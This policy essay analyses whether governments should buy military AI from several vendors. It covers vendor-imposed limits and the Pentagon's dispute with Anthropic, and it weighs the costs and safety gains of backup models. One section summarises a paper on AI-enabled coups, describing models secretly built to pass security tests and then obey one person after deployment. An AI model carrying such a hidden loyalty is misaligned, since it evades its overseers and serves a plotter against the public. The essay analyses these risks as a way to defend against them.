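A government with several vendors to choose from can insist on terms that make AI safer. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defense technology company, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that governments should make compliance with the laws of war a condition of bidding, and give extra credit for systems that are robust and easy to audit. Companies would then have a commercial reason to build such systems. This requires competition, because a government that can buy from only one company cannot reward a better rival.

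A government can also use its choice of vendors to remove safeguards that a company considers essential. In his memo calling for "any lawful use" contracts, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) interprets this as covering both contract terms and a model's built-in refusals, and concludes that the Pentagon does not want to rely on a model that refuses a lawful request.

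The Pentagon's position is that only the law should limit how the military uses AI, and the case for it rests on accountability. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) notes that elected leaders, unlike contractors, answer to voters, and that past suppliers of radar and jet engines had no veto over how the military used that equipment. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argues that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian, and that a vendor with such a ban in its contract gets a say in that decision.

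This argument applies whoever is in office. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, imagines a president in 2029 whose AI supplier refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many people who sympathized with Anthropic would probably want that president to be able to change suppliers.

Supporters of limits set by vendors argue that a company should not have to help with something it believes is wrong, and that its refusal can restrain a government that is abusing its power. Wiblin, in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, argues that democracy lets elected leaders make military decisions but does not oblige companies to supply whatever they demand. A careful defense secretary might also welcome limits that would bind a less scrupulous successor. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist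 poll in which almost twice as many Americans backed limits set by AI companies as wanted the military to have unrestricted use. The poll shows that the limits are popular, but Luckey's objection is about who should set them.

Rozenshtein and Wiblin disagree less than this suggests. Both accept that a company may refuse and that a government may then buy elsewhere. Both also object to the supply-chain-risk designation, which the Pentagon defends as a security measure. The question for procurement is whether a company's refusal still restrains the government once it has other suppliers.

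Past refusals by AI companies have delayed the military more than they have stopped it. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir quickly took over the contract, as Toh and Mullins recount. In February 2026 OpenAI announced its classified deal within hours of the order against Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

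The more suppliers a government has, the less likely it is that all of them will refuse a particular use. If each company has a 70 percent chance of refusing and decides independently, the chance that every supplier refuses falls from 70 percent with one supplier to 24 percent with four. Real companies, however, watch one another. A ban on one company may make the others more willing to agree, while protests by employees at several companies could push them all toward refusing.

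But a vendor's refusal can have an effect even if it doesn't cut off the government's supply of AI. OpenAI amended its Pentagon deal after an outcry that included an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. The new wording bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI probably would not have made the change if either Anthropic or the Pentagon had quietly accepted the other's terms.

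The amendment's effect is uncertain. Tillipman notes that it begins with "consistent with applicable laws," which leaves the government to interpret those laws. The word "intentionally" might also allow surveillance that happens as a by-product of another task. If OpenAI objected, a dispute could take months or years to resolve, and other transaction agreements need not include the standard dispute process. OpenAI says its own technical controls can block a forbidden use as it happens, but it is unclear whether those controls or the "any lawful use" clause would prevail.

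Anthropic did not have a dependable veto even as the only supplier. Wiblin says Anthropic's contract did not let it cut off the military suddenly. The Washington Post reported that if the company had tried, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until the government had a replacement. Depending on one vendor is therefore a poor way to restrain a government, even for people who agree with the vendor's limits.

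Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should settle these questions, because procurement was not designed for them. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, supports Anthropic's two limits but reaches a similar conclusion, because a new chief executive could drop them, the company probably cannot see how the military uses its model on some classified systems, and voters may stop pressing for a law if they think a contract already protects them. Allenhöfer has more faith in procurement, though only as a complement to binding rules. She writes about governments that want to restrain their suppliers, whereas Tillipman worries that the government itself may need limits.

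A law restraining the government would apply whichever company supplied the AI, so buyers could keep several vendors without losing that restraint. Until such a law exists, protecting companies that refuse government demands would at least preserve their ability to start a public debate. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) recommends that people who dislike the government forcing companies to comply seek stronger legal protections around procurement. NSPM-11's termination provision has the opposite effect, because it gives companies more to lose if they refuse repeatedly.

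### Concentrated power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and those people could refuse. The paper describes three ways in which AI could remove that obstacle:

- Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
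- The head of an AI company could secretly build models that pass security tests but obey that person once the military has deployed them.
- A few people in a company or government could have sole access to much stronger AI than anyone else, and use it for cyberattacks, weapons design or planning.

The paper recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would help most against secret loyalties. If one company's models run every military system, a single secret loyalty could affect all of them. With two suppliers, a plotter who controlled one would still have to face the other's systems.

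The protection that several vendors offer against hidden loyalties depends partly on how the government divides the work. If one company's models run all of its air defense and another's run logistics, a hidden loyalty in the air defense models still gives someone control of air defense. Having two companies' models work on the same critical task, and acting only when they agree, would be safer, but it would also be slower and could be dangerous in an emergency. Correlated errors are a smaller concern here because two companies are unlikely to plant the same loyalty by accident. A shared integrator is a bigger concern because the company that connects both models to the government's systems may be able to change the instructions both receive.

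A second supplier does not stop leaders who want AI that is loyal only to them, and it might even help them, because they could turn to whichever company was willing to build it. Vendors' limits on use are weaker for the same reason when vendors are easy to replace. The paper therefore also calls for principles on how governments may use advanced AI and for more oversight of the companies that develop it.

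Having several vendors also gives only partial protection against exclusive access. Competition makes it less likely that one company will be far ahead, but a procurement contract covers the models a company sells, not the stronger ones it may keep to itself. In late June 2026, after the export-control order, only organizations that the US government had approved could use Mythos 5. Officials had a safety reason, because the model could find and exploit software flaws, but a policy like that could leave a small group with abilities that nobody else could match. Having more vendors would not change this if the government controlled access to all of their best models.

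Davidson and colleagues describe a future possibility that has no close precedent. The strength of their argument depends largely on how much governments come to rely on AI for work that people could now refuse to do. But buying from several providers also protects against more ordinary failures, so a government can have reason to follow this part of their advice even if it thinks a coup is unlikely.

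### What each added model costs

Testing, approving and monitoring a model continues after the agency deploys it. According to a Lieber Institute article, software updates, retraining and new data all change a military AI system, and a large enough change calls for another legal review of the weapon, possibly with new tests. An agency with four such systems that each changed that much once a year would face four reviews a year.

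Additional models can also make an agency less secure. The agency needs only one working model to keep a service running, but its data stays secret only if every model with access to it is secure. If each model independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking files in a given year, the chance that at least one of four models with access to the same files leaks them is almost 8 percent.

The main safety benefit of having several vendors is that an agency can stop using an unsafe model quickly. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone finds a serious flaw in the agency's model. Without an alternative, the agency might need 180 days to stop using it, which is how long the Pentagon gave itself to remove Claude. On average, it would spend nine days a year using a model it knew was unsafe. With a tested alternative that could take over within a week, the average would be about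 a third of a day. If the agency used both models daily, it would find flaws about twice as often, but the average would still be under a day.

This strongly favors having a second model, assuming the replacement does not have the same flaw. The argument also applies only to flaws that someone finds. An agency that splits one small testing team between two models will probably miss more problems in each, and it might use an unsafe model for years without knowing. The second model therefore needs its own testing budget, or a testing team that several agencies share.

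An agency can avoid some of the added risk by keeping the second model in reserve. Staff could run it on real tasks for a few days each year and give it access to sensitive data only on those days. The agency would have fewer active models to monitor and fewer ways to lose data than if it used both models all year, but its staff would know the reserve model less well when they needed it.

A third or fourth model would barely shorten the wait for a replacement and would need the same approvals as the second. Adding one is worth the cost mainly when it removes a risk that the first two share, for example because it runs on a different integrator's platform or comes from a company in another country.
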